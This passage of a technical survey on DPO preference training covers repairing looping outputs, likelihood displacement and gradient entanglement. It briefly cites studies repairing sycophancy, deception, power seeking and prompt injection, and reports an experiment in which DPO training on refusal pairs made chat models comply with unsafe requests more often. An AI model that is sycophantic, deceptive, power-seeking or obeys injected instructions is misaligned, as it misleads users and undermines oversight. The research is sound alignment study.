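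Irrelevant differences between the chosen and rejected responses are harder to catch. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) aimed to train small models to write summaries without invented content, and made its rejected responses by inserting errors into correct summaries. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, SFT gave a faithfulness score of 0.73. DPO scored 0.71 when the rejected summaries only had false names and other details swapped in. It scored 0.77 when they also contained a little unsupported material, but only 0.71 when at least half of the text had been paraphrased in this way. Lakara and colleagues think that heavy rewriting makes the model focus on the style of the chosen response instead of its accuracy. The gaps between scores are small, but the explanation fits how the loss works, since a pair doesn't indicate which of its differences matters.

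Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, add that a pair with a large gap in quality is of little use if the model already prefers the better response. They select questions by estimating how much the resulting pair would change the current model, which cut computation by a factor of three without making training less effective. This suggests that, for repairing failures, prompts the current model still fails on are more useful than a general collection of preferences.

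### Why the model's own failures are useful

There is a mathematical reason to take rejected responses from the model itself. Let $F$ be the set of all answers to a prompt that count as failures, and let $\pi_\theta(F\mid x)$ be the total probability that the model produces one of them. Differentiating the logarithm of this total gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(F\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\big|\;y\in F\big].$$

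The right-hand side is the average, over failures sampled from the model, of the gradient DPO uses to push down a rejected response. All pairs have equal weight at the start of training, so the rejected half of the first update pushes down the overall probability of failing on that prompt, including failures that nobody sampled. This does not hold when the rejected responses come from another source.

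The property holds exactly only for the first small training step, because the model then changes while the pairs stay the same. It also holds only for sampled answers, whereas Li and colleagues' system normally decodes greedily.

The equation also shows that the rejected responses in a repair dataset carry information because the failure test selects them. If $F$ contained every possible answer, its probability would always be 1 and the gradient would be zero, so rejecting the model's outputs at random would have no effect on average. Similarly, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) show in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a simplified version of online DPO, in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the model keeps generating new rejected ones, amounts to SFT on the chosen responses.

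Kim and colleagues recommend working in rounds. After each round, the updated model becomes the new reference model and helps to generate new pairs. They want the pairs to cover more good answers because, in their idealised analysis, an answer that appears in no pair gets no direct training signal, so a good answer missing from the data stays as unlikely as it was. New rounds can add such answers, and they also replace failures that the model has stopped producing. However, Pan and colleagues cite work in which relying too heavily on on-policy data made training unstable.

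### Is chosen quality or the gap more important?

Researchers disagree about which property of a pair drives improvement. Pan and colleagues argue that it is the quality of the chosen response. In their experiments, performance rose consistently when they improved the chosen responses and kept the rejected ones fixed, but changed little when they did the reverse and varied only the rejected ones. Better chosen responses also helped when the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed the same. In their view, a wide gap helps mainly because datasets with wide gaps tend to have better chosen responses.

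They support this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. It assumes that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If beta is 1 and the rejected responses are ordinary samples from the reference model, then the distribution of rejected responses, $\pi_l$, equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The two cancel and leave $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen responses. The trained model therefore imitates the chosen responses and cannot be better than they are.

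The formula also suggests why the quality of the rejected responses may matter little. If a developer replaces some of the rejected answers about Sydney with gibberish, the quality gap widens, but the ratio for good answers hardly changes because gibberish was never among the chosen responses. A rejected response should therefore contain the failure that needs repair. An answer full of spelling mistakes is worse than a correct one, but rejecting it does not discourage the model from giving in to the user.

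Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put more weight on the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. They found that a model can improve by learning from pairs in which both answers are worse than its own. They removed the stronger models' answers from a public preference dataset and trained two Llama 3 models on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's benchmark average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. The 3-billion-parameter model started at 57.8 and scored 54.0 after SFT and 59.0 after DPO.

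Another test used the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers as the chosen responses and the 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the rejected ones. Training on these pairs raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, while swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered it to 63.2. It therefore mattered which model's answers were chosen, although these effects are small.

Geng and colleagues also tested the idea on the full training recipe of Tülu 3, an open model. Tülu 3's developers had built its preference data from large models' answers and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as chosen responses and answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one as rejected responses. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks. They conclude that chosen responses need only be about as good as the model's own,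 and that above this threshold the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses matters most.

Their simplest experiment is the most instructive for repair. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. Geng and colleagues trained it on answers with two or three headings:

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings per answer afterwards |
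|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards three headings. DPO then taught it that more headings were better, and it made almost every word a heading. Pan and colleagues' formula partly explains this. With beta at 0.1, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, so a feature that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones gains a factor of 1,024. A model can therefore go well beyond its chosen responses when beta is small, so the claim that their quality sets the limit is safest when beta is large. The formula can't explain the whole effect because no training answer had anything like 81 headings, so the model must have generalised from the difference between two and three.

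The same thing can happen by accident in a repair dataset. If the corrections are usually shorter than the failures, or more often open with "No", training may exaggerate those features.

Evidence is mixed on how large the gap between the chosen and rejected responses should be. Pan and colleagues cite two studies that favour large gaps and two that found moderate gaps best. The gap's size matters less as a question when a developer has verified correct answers, because pairing a failure with one of them provides both a good chosen response and a clear gap.

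### How far the failure rates fell

Cardoso and colleagues tested their models on 496 pages. They counted a transcription as a loop if it reached the output limit and contained repeated stretches of text. Their headline result is a relative reduction of up to 87.6%. Converted into pages, the results for all five models are:

| Model | Looping pages after SFT | Looping pages after SFT and DPO | Quality score after SFT | Quality score after SFT and DPO |
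|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 2 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 80 | 20 | 0.640 | 0.654 |

The 87.6% is a fall from eight pages to one, so a few unusual pages could change the percentage a great deal. The Gemma result is much stronger evidence, because 60 fewer pages looped. The count also fell for all five models, which is reassuring. Quality held steady or improved slightly for four of them, but fell by 0.026 for the smaller Qwen model.

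Cardoso and colleagues say they kept the benchmark out of model selection, but they also say they chose the DPO settings partly by benchmark performance, so the figures may be a little optimistic.

In Wang and colleagues' system, loops could stretch a job of about 28 minutes to as much as 160. They trained on each kind of loop for three passes, at a cost of 15 to 18 GPU-hours each:

| Repeated element | Test cases | Loops before DPO | Loops after DPO |
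|---|---|---|---|
| Business rule | 30 | 13–30% | 0% |
| Method name | 25 | 60% | 2% |
| Diagram keyword | 28 | 45% | 0% |

The drops from 60% and 45% are too large to be plausibly due to chance. The business-rule result is less certain. Its starting rate is a range because the unchanged system looped on 4 of 30 cases in one run and 9 of 30 in another. With 4 of 30 as the starting rate, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.11 for a fall to zero, although Wang and colleagues report less than 0.001 for every kind of loop. Zero loops in 30 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The 2% cannot be a simple count from one run, since one loop in 25 cases would be 4%.

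Wang and colleagues also varied the number of repeats in the rejected responses. Loop rates were 5% to 8% after training with 2 repeats and 0% to 2% after training with 8 or 16, a difference of one or two cases on test sets of this size. They do not report answer quality after DPO, so a model that had learned to stop too early would look just as successful in their table.

Li and colleagues did measure quality, mainly through role accuracy, the share of speaking turns that the model attributes to the right person, with missed turns counted as errors. On English interviews, role accuracy rose from 64.5% to 97.3% after DPO, and the word error rate fell from 45.5% to 4.8%. Most of the gain came from ending the loops. Before DPO, the model left about a third of the speech untranscribed because it had used up its retries. Afterwards, it left only 3.2%. On the turns it did transcribe, role accuracy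 rose from 95.4% to 98.3%.

DPO also made training far more consistent. Before it, role accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.79 depending on the random seed, and afterwards the standard deviation across seeds was 0.002. But there were just 29 English test interviews, and Li and colleagues had synthesised both voices from transcripts because the original dataset contains only the participant's side. On 26 sessions of real Chinese interviews, with the voices altered for privacy, role accuracy rose from 0.570 to 0.757. The training pairs showed missed turns, and after DPO the model missed hardly any in these sessions, but it still attributed about a quarter of turns to the wrong person.

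### Did the contrast do the work?

DPO also shows the model more correct answers, and these alone might explain the improvement. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the DPO stage with more SFT. Role accuracy reached only 0.684 on the English interviews and 0.568 on the Chinese ones, both changes no larger than the variation between seeds. The correct transcripts alone therefore did little, and most of the improvement must have come from the looping transcripts. Cardoso and colleagues report no such control, so extra training on good transcriptions may account for part of their improvement.

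This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that the rejected half of each pair matters little. However, they varied the general quality of rejected responses, whereas Li and colleagues used one specific failure that the model often produced. SFT had already trained that model on correct transcripts for the whole training set, but it hadn't taught the model to avoid loops because correct transcripts never contain them.

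Li and colleagues also tested whether the failures had to be real, by replacing the model's loops with artificial errors such as swapped roles, cut-off text and artificial loops. Role accuracy still reached 0.910 on the English interviews, but it varied about 18 times as much between seeds. On the Chinese interviews it reached 0.682, roughly halfway between no DPO and DPO with real failures. The real failures clearly worked better, but they were all loops and the artificial ones were a mixture, so the type of error may explain some of the difference. Wang and colleagues got good results with constructed loops alone, so an accurate imitation of the failure may be enough when its form is simple.

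For Lakara and colleagues' summaries, DPO's advantage over SFT shrank as the models grew:

| Parameters | Faithfulness after SFT | Faithfulness after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The larger models had less room to improve. The inserted errors may also resemble the larger models' mistakes less closely than the smaller models'. If so, failures collected from each model would be a better test, but Lakara and colleagues did not try that.

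Loops can also be stopped without DPO. Wang and colleagues eliminated all three kinds without any training by switching from greedy decoding to beam search, which tracks several candidate texts at once. With the right stopping rule, none of 20 runs got stuck, compared with 77% of 22 runs under greedy decoding. A penalty on tokens that had already appeared also removed the business-rule loops, but not the other two kinds. Beam search needed about five times as much memory for the text in progress and took about 19% longer, whereas DPO requires a one-time training step.

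### Why repetition is a favourable case

Repetition suits this method unusually well because a few lines of code can detect it, so collecting hundreds of failures takes little effort and the labels are almost always right. The three groups also had correct answers to use as chosen responses. Each of their models did one narrow task, and the test prompts closely resembled the training prompts. Only Li and colleagues relied purely on failures from the model being trained (on-policy failures). The other two groups also succeeded, which suggests that using strictly on-policy failures is helpful but not essential.

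The results are much weaker evidence about general assistants. None of the three groups tested whether their models had lost other abilities, which matters more for a chatbot than for a transcription system. Researchers are also more likely to publish a repair that worked than one that failed, so we can't tell from a handful of successes how often the method works.

### Failures that are harder to define

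Chen and colleagues' study covers failures such as sycophancy, deception and power seeking, for which there is often no single correct answer. Their AI agents worked on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents could not use benchmark data or the outputs of stronger models, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not seen.

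The study is good evidence that models can learn from their own outputs, which 74% of the methods used, but it is weaker evidence about DPO. Across all ten failures, only 28% of the methods relied mainly on preference optimisation, while 56% relied on SFT. The best method against deception was a form of SFT that trained the model to repeat its own honest answers under pressure, using matched prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true.

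An experiment on sycophancy compared training objectives, but it doesn't isolate DPO. Chen and colleagues ran the search again under different restrictions and measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the best method closed:

| Permitted methods | Share of the distance closed |
|---|---|
| SFT on public data | 6.0% |
| SFT on any data the agents could build | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term that trains the model towards a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
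| Any method | 26.4% |

The three restricted searches excluded preference optimisation. The winning method in the unrestricted search didn't depend on it either, as it trained the model to imitate a version of itself whose internal activations the agents had pushed away from sycophancy. The experiment therefore shows that SFT alone did poorly on this failure, but not that DPO would have done better. The closest thing to a direct comparison is the agents' switch from SFT to preference optimisation on jailbreaks and overconfident answers.

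Power seeking is the failure on which DPO is most likely to have worked, since nearly every method for it used DPO or something similar. It was also the only failure for which better methods clearly used more data. The lowest-scoring tenth of methods trained on an average of 286 examples, and the highest-scoring tenth on an average of 530. But the better methods differed in other ways too, so adding pairs to a given method might not help.

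For all ten failures, the best repair method also lowered scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. For five of them, the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only when a drop was statistically clear, which at their sample sizes meant more than about 11 to 13 points.

In another test, the agents saw results from only one benchmark. Against prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, the best method closed 71% of the distance on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% and −12%, where the negative figure means the model did worse than before training. A developer who retests only on prompts like those in the training pairs could easily miss this.

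## Why can the good answer become less likely while the loss falls?

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two changes in log-probability. Adding the same amount $c$ to both leaves the margin, and therefore the loss, as it was:

$$\beta(\Delta_w + c) - \beta(\Delta_l + c) = \beta\Delta_w - \beta\Delta_l$$

In the running example, training left the correction about Canberra with a log-probability of −38 nats and the agreement about Sydney with −50, for a loss of 0.168. If they had finished at −60 and −72, the loss would have been the same, because the gap between them would still be 12 nats. But the correction, which started at −40, would have become about 485 million times less likely than it was before training.

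The correction's log-probability can also fall without limit, but it can rise by at most 40 nats, because a log-probability cannot exceed zero. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that the loss approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, whatever the chosen response's probability.

The DPO loss can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely. This can happen even though every training step pushes the chosen response up with the same weight as it pushes the rejected one down, because both responses depend on the same network parameters. Each push therefore also changes the probability of the other response.

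### The condition for both answers to fall

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which is the direction in weight space that raises it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected response. A DPO step moves the weights by a small multiple of $g_w - g_l$. To a first approximation, the two log-probabilities then change by

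$$\Delta\log\pi_w \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_l \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times the familiar weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. It appears in both lines, so a positive inner product drags the chosen response down and props the rejected one up. The gap between them still grows, by $C\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which cannot be negative.

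Both log-probabilities fall when

$$\|g_w\|^2 < \langle g_w, g_l\rangle < \|g_l\|^2.$$

Dividing this condition by the lengths of the two gradients shows that the chosen response becomes less likely when the cosine of the angle between them exceeds $\|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$. Suppose the chosen gradient has length 3 and the rejected one length 5, which gives a threshold of 0.6. With a cosine of 0.5, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by +1.5 and that of the rejected one by −17.5, in units of $C$. With a cosine of 0.8, the changes are −3 and −13. If the two gradients had the same length, the chosen response could not become less likely under this approximation, because a cosine never exceeds 1.

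Yuan and colleagues report that the gradient for the rejected response is often larger than the gradient for the chosen one. This may be because a token with probability $p$ contributes a push proportional to $1-p$, so the pushes from the rejected response grow as training makes its tokens less likely. A longer rejected response also contributes more terms. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the cosine between the two gradients was typically positive when they trained models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters.

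If the chosen gradient is much longer than the rejected one, both answers become more likely instead. In Yuan and colleagues' runs on Reddit summaries, the log-probabilities of held-out chosen and rejected summaries moved up and down together from step to step. Both fell overall with Llama-3 8B, but both rose with Mistral 7B, especially late in training. A rise in both may be worse for a developer who is trying to remove a failure, because the failed answer becomes more likely while the loss falls.

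### Why shared wording makes it worse

If two answers start with the same words, those words cancel out of the update, but words they share after they first differ do not. Suppose the chosen response is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment", and the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.6 after "Negative". The chosen response pushes the logit of "sentiment" up by $0.1w$ and the rejected response pushes it down by $0.4w$, where $w$ is the pair's weight. If the model represents the two contexts almost identically, each push affects both, so the net push is $-0.3w$ and "sentiment" becomes less likely even in the chosen response.

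"Positive" becomes more likely, since only the chosen response contains it. But each shared word after it can become slightly less likely, and over a long shared ending these decreases can outweigh the gain, making the whole response less likely. Yuan and colleagues prove this for a simplified model, assuming that the shared words are at least as likely after the right word as after the wrong one.

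They tested the idea by training GPT-2 small, a very small model by current standards, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the log-probability of the chosen response rose. It fell when both answers continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of the two contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients of the words shared by both answers were closely aligned, with some cosines near 1. *GAW-PO* (2026) uses this observation in a training method that protects tokens in the rejected response whose gradients align with those of the chosen response.

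In the GPT-2 test, the chosen response became less likely even though the measured gradients never crossed the threshold at which the theory predicts that both responses will become less likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation is too loose. They predicted the direction of the effect correctly, but the inequality did not precisely predict when it would occur.

In repair data, the position of the shared text matters as much as its amount. In Wang and colleagues' example of a loop, the shared lines came first, so they cancel. It is much riskier to make the chosen response by fixing one wrong name near the start of a long failed answer, because nearly everything after the name is the same.

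### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the phenomenon its usual name, likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses, and they apply the same test to a single pair. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses the term for a more extreme effect, DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses to zero.

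When the chosen response becomes less likely, other responses must become more likely. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, such as the same correction in other words, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as a response with the opposite meaning.

In the simplest experiments by Razin and colleagues, each prompt contains a statement and asks whether the model would say it, and the answer is a single token. They first gave each model one pass of SFT on 1,000 such prompts. They then ran DPO separately on each of ten randomly chosen prompts, for 100 steps with one pair of tokens, and left out runs in which the loss ever rose. Because each run used one prompt and single-token answers, a fall in the good answer's probability can't be due to conflicts between pairs or to wording the two answers share.

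The chosen token still lost probability at some point in every case:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Token with the largest gain by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | " Yes" (+0.60) |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | " No" (+0.44) |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | "Yes" (+0.71) |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "No" (+0.84) |
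| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | " yes" (+0.69) |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Sure" (+0.86) |

The best-known result, in the second row, is that training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by 0.40 on average after five steps. The largest fall in the preferred answer's probability, from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B, was harmless by comparison, because almost all of the lost probability went to "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. The tokenizer treats these as separate tokens, but a reader would take them as the same answer.

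The falls are the largest between any two steps, not the change from start to finish. In four of the six rows, the chosen token was more likely after 100 steps than before DPO began. It had either peaked and partly fallen back, or dipped early and recovered. The surge of "Yes" in OLMo-1B was also temporary, since by step 25 the largest gains were for variants of "no". The experiments are therefore weaker evidence of lasting damage than the size of the falls suggests. But a normal DPO run passes over each pair only once or a few times, so the first few steps may be the ones that matter.

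Razin and colleagues saw similar falls in models that had skipped the SFT stage, which rules out SFT as a necessary cause.

### How preferring "No" to "Never" can raise "Yes"

This happens because of how a model computes its logits. Before predicting a token, the network condenses the whole context into a vector, the hidden state $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary also has a vector, its unembedding $W_z$, and the token's logit is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$. Tokens with related meanings tend to have related vectors.

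DPO widens the gap between the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens, and the hidden state moves in the direction that widens it fastest, which is the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. Every other token's logit changes according to how well its own vector aligns with that direction. When the chosen and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

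An invented example with two-dimensional vectors makes this concrete. Let "No" be (−3, 1), "Never" (−4, −1) and "Yes" (3, 1), where the first coordinate stands roughly for agreement. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 2). Moving the hidden state by 0.3 times this vector changes the logit of "No" by −0.3, that of "Never" by −1.8 and that of "Yes" by +1.5. If these were the only three tokens, the probabilities might change as follows:

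| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 85% | 58% |
| "Never" | 5% | 1% |
| "Yes" | 10% | 41% |

The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 1.5 nats, so the loss has fallen. "Never" started with little probability, so its fall freed little, and most of the probability that "No" lost went to "Yes".

Training changes both the token vectors and the hidden state, and the change to the token vectors favours the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden state stays fixed and each answer is one token long, the chosen token never becomes less likely. Yuan and colleagues reach the same conclusion under the same restriction. The falls in the chosen token's probability in the single-token experiments must therefore come from changes in the hidden state.

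### A similarity score for longer answers

For answers of more than one token, the hidden states of the two answers also matter. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar they are, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Write $h^w_k$ for the hidden state from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen response, and $h^l_k$ for the same in the rejected response. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\; \sum_{k} h^l_{k} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^w_k \Big\|^2.$$

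The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden states, minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood.

The CHES formula has the same form as the entanglement condition, an inner product minus a squared length, but uses hidden states instead of gradients. Computing it therefore takes only one forward pass over the data. The exact expression multiplies each pair of hidden states by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions, and CHES simplifies this by setting every coefficient to 1. Razin and colleagues justify the simplification by measuring the coefficients, of which a little over 69% were positive.

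To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. From each ranking they took 512 pairs at each of five levels of similarity: the lowest scores, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest scores. They trained a separate model on each group for one pass. On UltraFeedback, the results followed the order of the scores for every model. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell most in the highest-scoring group and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar.

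Two simpler measures failed the same test. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, which earlier work had linked to displacement. The other was the inner product of the two final hidden states. With either measure, chosen responses became more likely at almost every level of similarity. This doesn't refute the argument about shared endings, which concerns pairs identical except for a word or so. Ordinary preference data contains few such pairs for edit distance to pick out.

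CHES is sensitive to response length. Hidden states in current models nearly always have positive inner products, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the first part of the formula. If the rejected total points in the same direction as the chosen total but has twice the norm, the score is plus one times the squared norm of the chosen total. If it has half the norm, the score is minus one half times that squared norm. Among the pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often the longer one. Rejected responses that loop until the length limit would often produce such pairs, so datasets meant to repair repetition are worth checking for them.

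### When training to refuse made models refuse less

In their most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO for its ordinary purpose. They tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. For each of about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, they sampled two answers from the model being trained. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the better one.

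Because the models already refused most requests, both the chosen and the rejected answer were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After one pass of DPO, the share of training prompts refused fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The chosen refusals had become less likely, and some of their probability had moved to answers that complied with the request.

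Nothing in the data favoured compliance over refusal. As with "No" and "Never", a preference between two refusals probably moves the model in a direction that has little to do with refusing. Training on only the pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset. Training on only the pairs with two compliant answers did too, but this is less surprising because every chosen response in those pairs is compliant.

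The high learning rate may have made the drop in refusals worse. Razin and colleagues used the largest rate at which the loss was still lower at the end of training than at the start, which was five times the rate in the original DPO experiments. With a lower rate, the model might have kept more of its refusals, and the loss would still have fallen.

They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, and trained again at the same learning rate. This time the refusal rate rose, and it rose more than when they kept all the pairs and added a supervised term for the chosen response to the loss. Filtering worked with up to 15% of the pairs, but above that the refusal rate fell again. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have higher scores than pairs with one of each.

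Some of the protection in this result may come from training less. Five per cent of the data is about 18 pairs, which fit into a single update at the stated batch size of 32, while one pass over the full dataset takes about 12 updates. Less training cannot be the whole explanation, because it would not by itself raise the refusal rate. A comparison with a random 5% of the pairs would have shown how much the score contributed.

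Razin and colleagues also built pairs from human-labelled answers by other models, in which the chosen response was always a refusal and the rejected one always complied. Training on these pairs raised the log-probability of the chosen responses and didn't reduce refusals, although it used a lower learning rate. Off-policy pairs with a clear contrast therefore did better than on-policy pairs without one, which agrees with the filtering result. A repair dataset that required every rejected response to contain the failure would have excluded all the pairs of two refusals.

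Similar pairs can also be kept rather than discarded. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) accepts that they can cause displacement but argues that they still carry useful local information, and that a margin-based loss is unsuitable for extracting it.

### Other explanations

Ren and Sutherland suggested that displacement is caused by the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely token moves probability to the most likely one. Razin and colleagues proved that, for a fixed hidden state, the squeezing effect cannot cause displacement alone, because in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, the upward push on the chosen token always offsets it.

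Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, offer a different account, based on an imbalance between gradients that cancels out when training updates the model's weights. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities and find that, as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its gradient explodes while that of the chosen response vanishes. They conclude that DPO gradually turns into a method for suppressing rejected responses. But a given change in the weights changes a probability in proportion to its current size. This factor exactly cancels the imbalance, so the loss gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal in size.

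Their toy experiment, which used a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, is still informative. Two of the responses never appeared in the training pairs. The chosen responses first became more likely and later less likely, while the two unseen responses gained probability. The effect was milder when both responses in a pair started with a high probability, as on-policy responses would. The refusal experiment shows that on-policy responses offer only limited protection, since all of its original pairs were on-policy.

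Pairs in a full dataset also affect one another. When Kim and colleagues trained on many pairs together, they observed that updates from one pair changed related answers in others, which they consider a possible cause of displacement. In Razin and colleagues' theory, other pairs can also add to the fall in a chosen response's probability, most obviously when the chosen response to one prompt is the rejected response to another. Matched controls against sycophancy have this structure. "Yes" is the right opening when the user says Australia's capital is Canberra and the wrong one when the user says it is Sydney, so the two kinds of pair push the probability of the same word in opposite directions in similar contexts. The controls are still worth having, but the developer should check both kinds of prompt after training.

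### When a fall does no harm

Some decline is simply arithmetic. If a model changes in any way at all, the log-probability of texts sampled from its old version must fall on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le 0$$

*MaPPO* (2025) recounts that Rafailov and colleagues used this fact to argue that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. The argument works if the chosen responses are typical of what the reference model writes, which is roughly true after SFT on those same responses, but it doesn't hold in general. If both responses in each pair come from the reference model, the equation restricts only their combined average, so the likelihood of chosen responses can rise as long as that of rejected responses falls further.

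Developers also rarely care about the exact wording of a chosen response. The correction about Canberra had a probability of about 4 in $10^{18}$ before training, so no user was likely to read it. The total probability of all good corrections can rise while this one becomes rarer. When a task has only a few correct answers, there are fewer alternatives that could become more likely instead. Razin and colleagues give the example of mathematics, where earlier studies had found that DPO tends to lower benchmark scores. Producing an exact transcript is a similar task. For general instruction following, they think displacement may often be benign, because DPO has often improved models there.

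Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether a high likelihood for chosen responses is desirable. They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related losses at six settings each. A reward model compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models. Neither a higher likelihood for the chosen responses nor a wider gap between chosen and rejected ones reliably brought better answers. A slightly lower likelihood tended to go with more varied output and better performance on new prompts, while a higher one went with better recall of facts. These results are correlations across training runs, and they rely on a reward model rather than human judges, but they count against treating every fall as damage. They also suggest that a fall does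 more harm to a repair about facts, such as the one about Canberra, than to a repair of tone.

Evidence from 2026 is similarly mixed. Chen, Wu and colleagues rebalanced the two pushes during training to make the chosen response's probability less likely to fall. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised DPO's benchmark average only from 44.8 to 45.3. With Mistral-7B, the average rose from 24.3 to 36.4, but the ordinary DPO run had clearly failed. It scored 22.7% on ARC, a set of mostly four-option science questions, slightly worse than guessing, while models trained with most of the other losses they tried scored about 60% without rebalancing.

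## Why do some prompts end in endless repetition?

After DPO, a model may answer most prompts normally but get stuck on a few, repeating a phrase until it reaches the length limit. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), includes two such answers from small chat models. In one, the model says goodbye and then thanks the user again and again. In the other, advice about calf exercises turns into a long string of questions that all begin "What if it makes you".

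The model kept generating text after the goodbye answer was complete. A model loops endlessly only if a repeated phrase becomes likely and the end-of-sequence token stays unlikely, and DPO can contribute to both.

### How a loop keeps itself going

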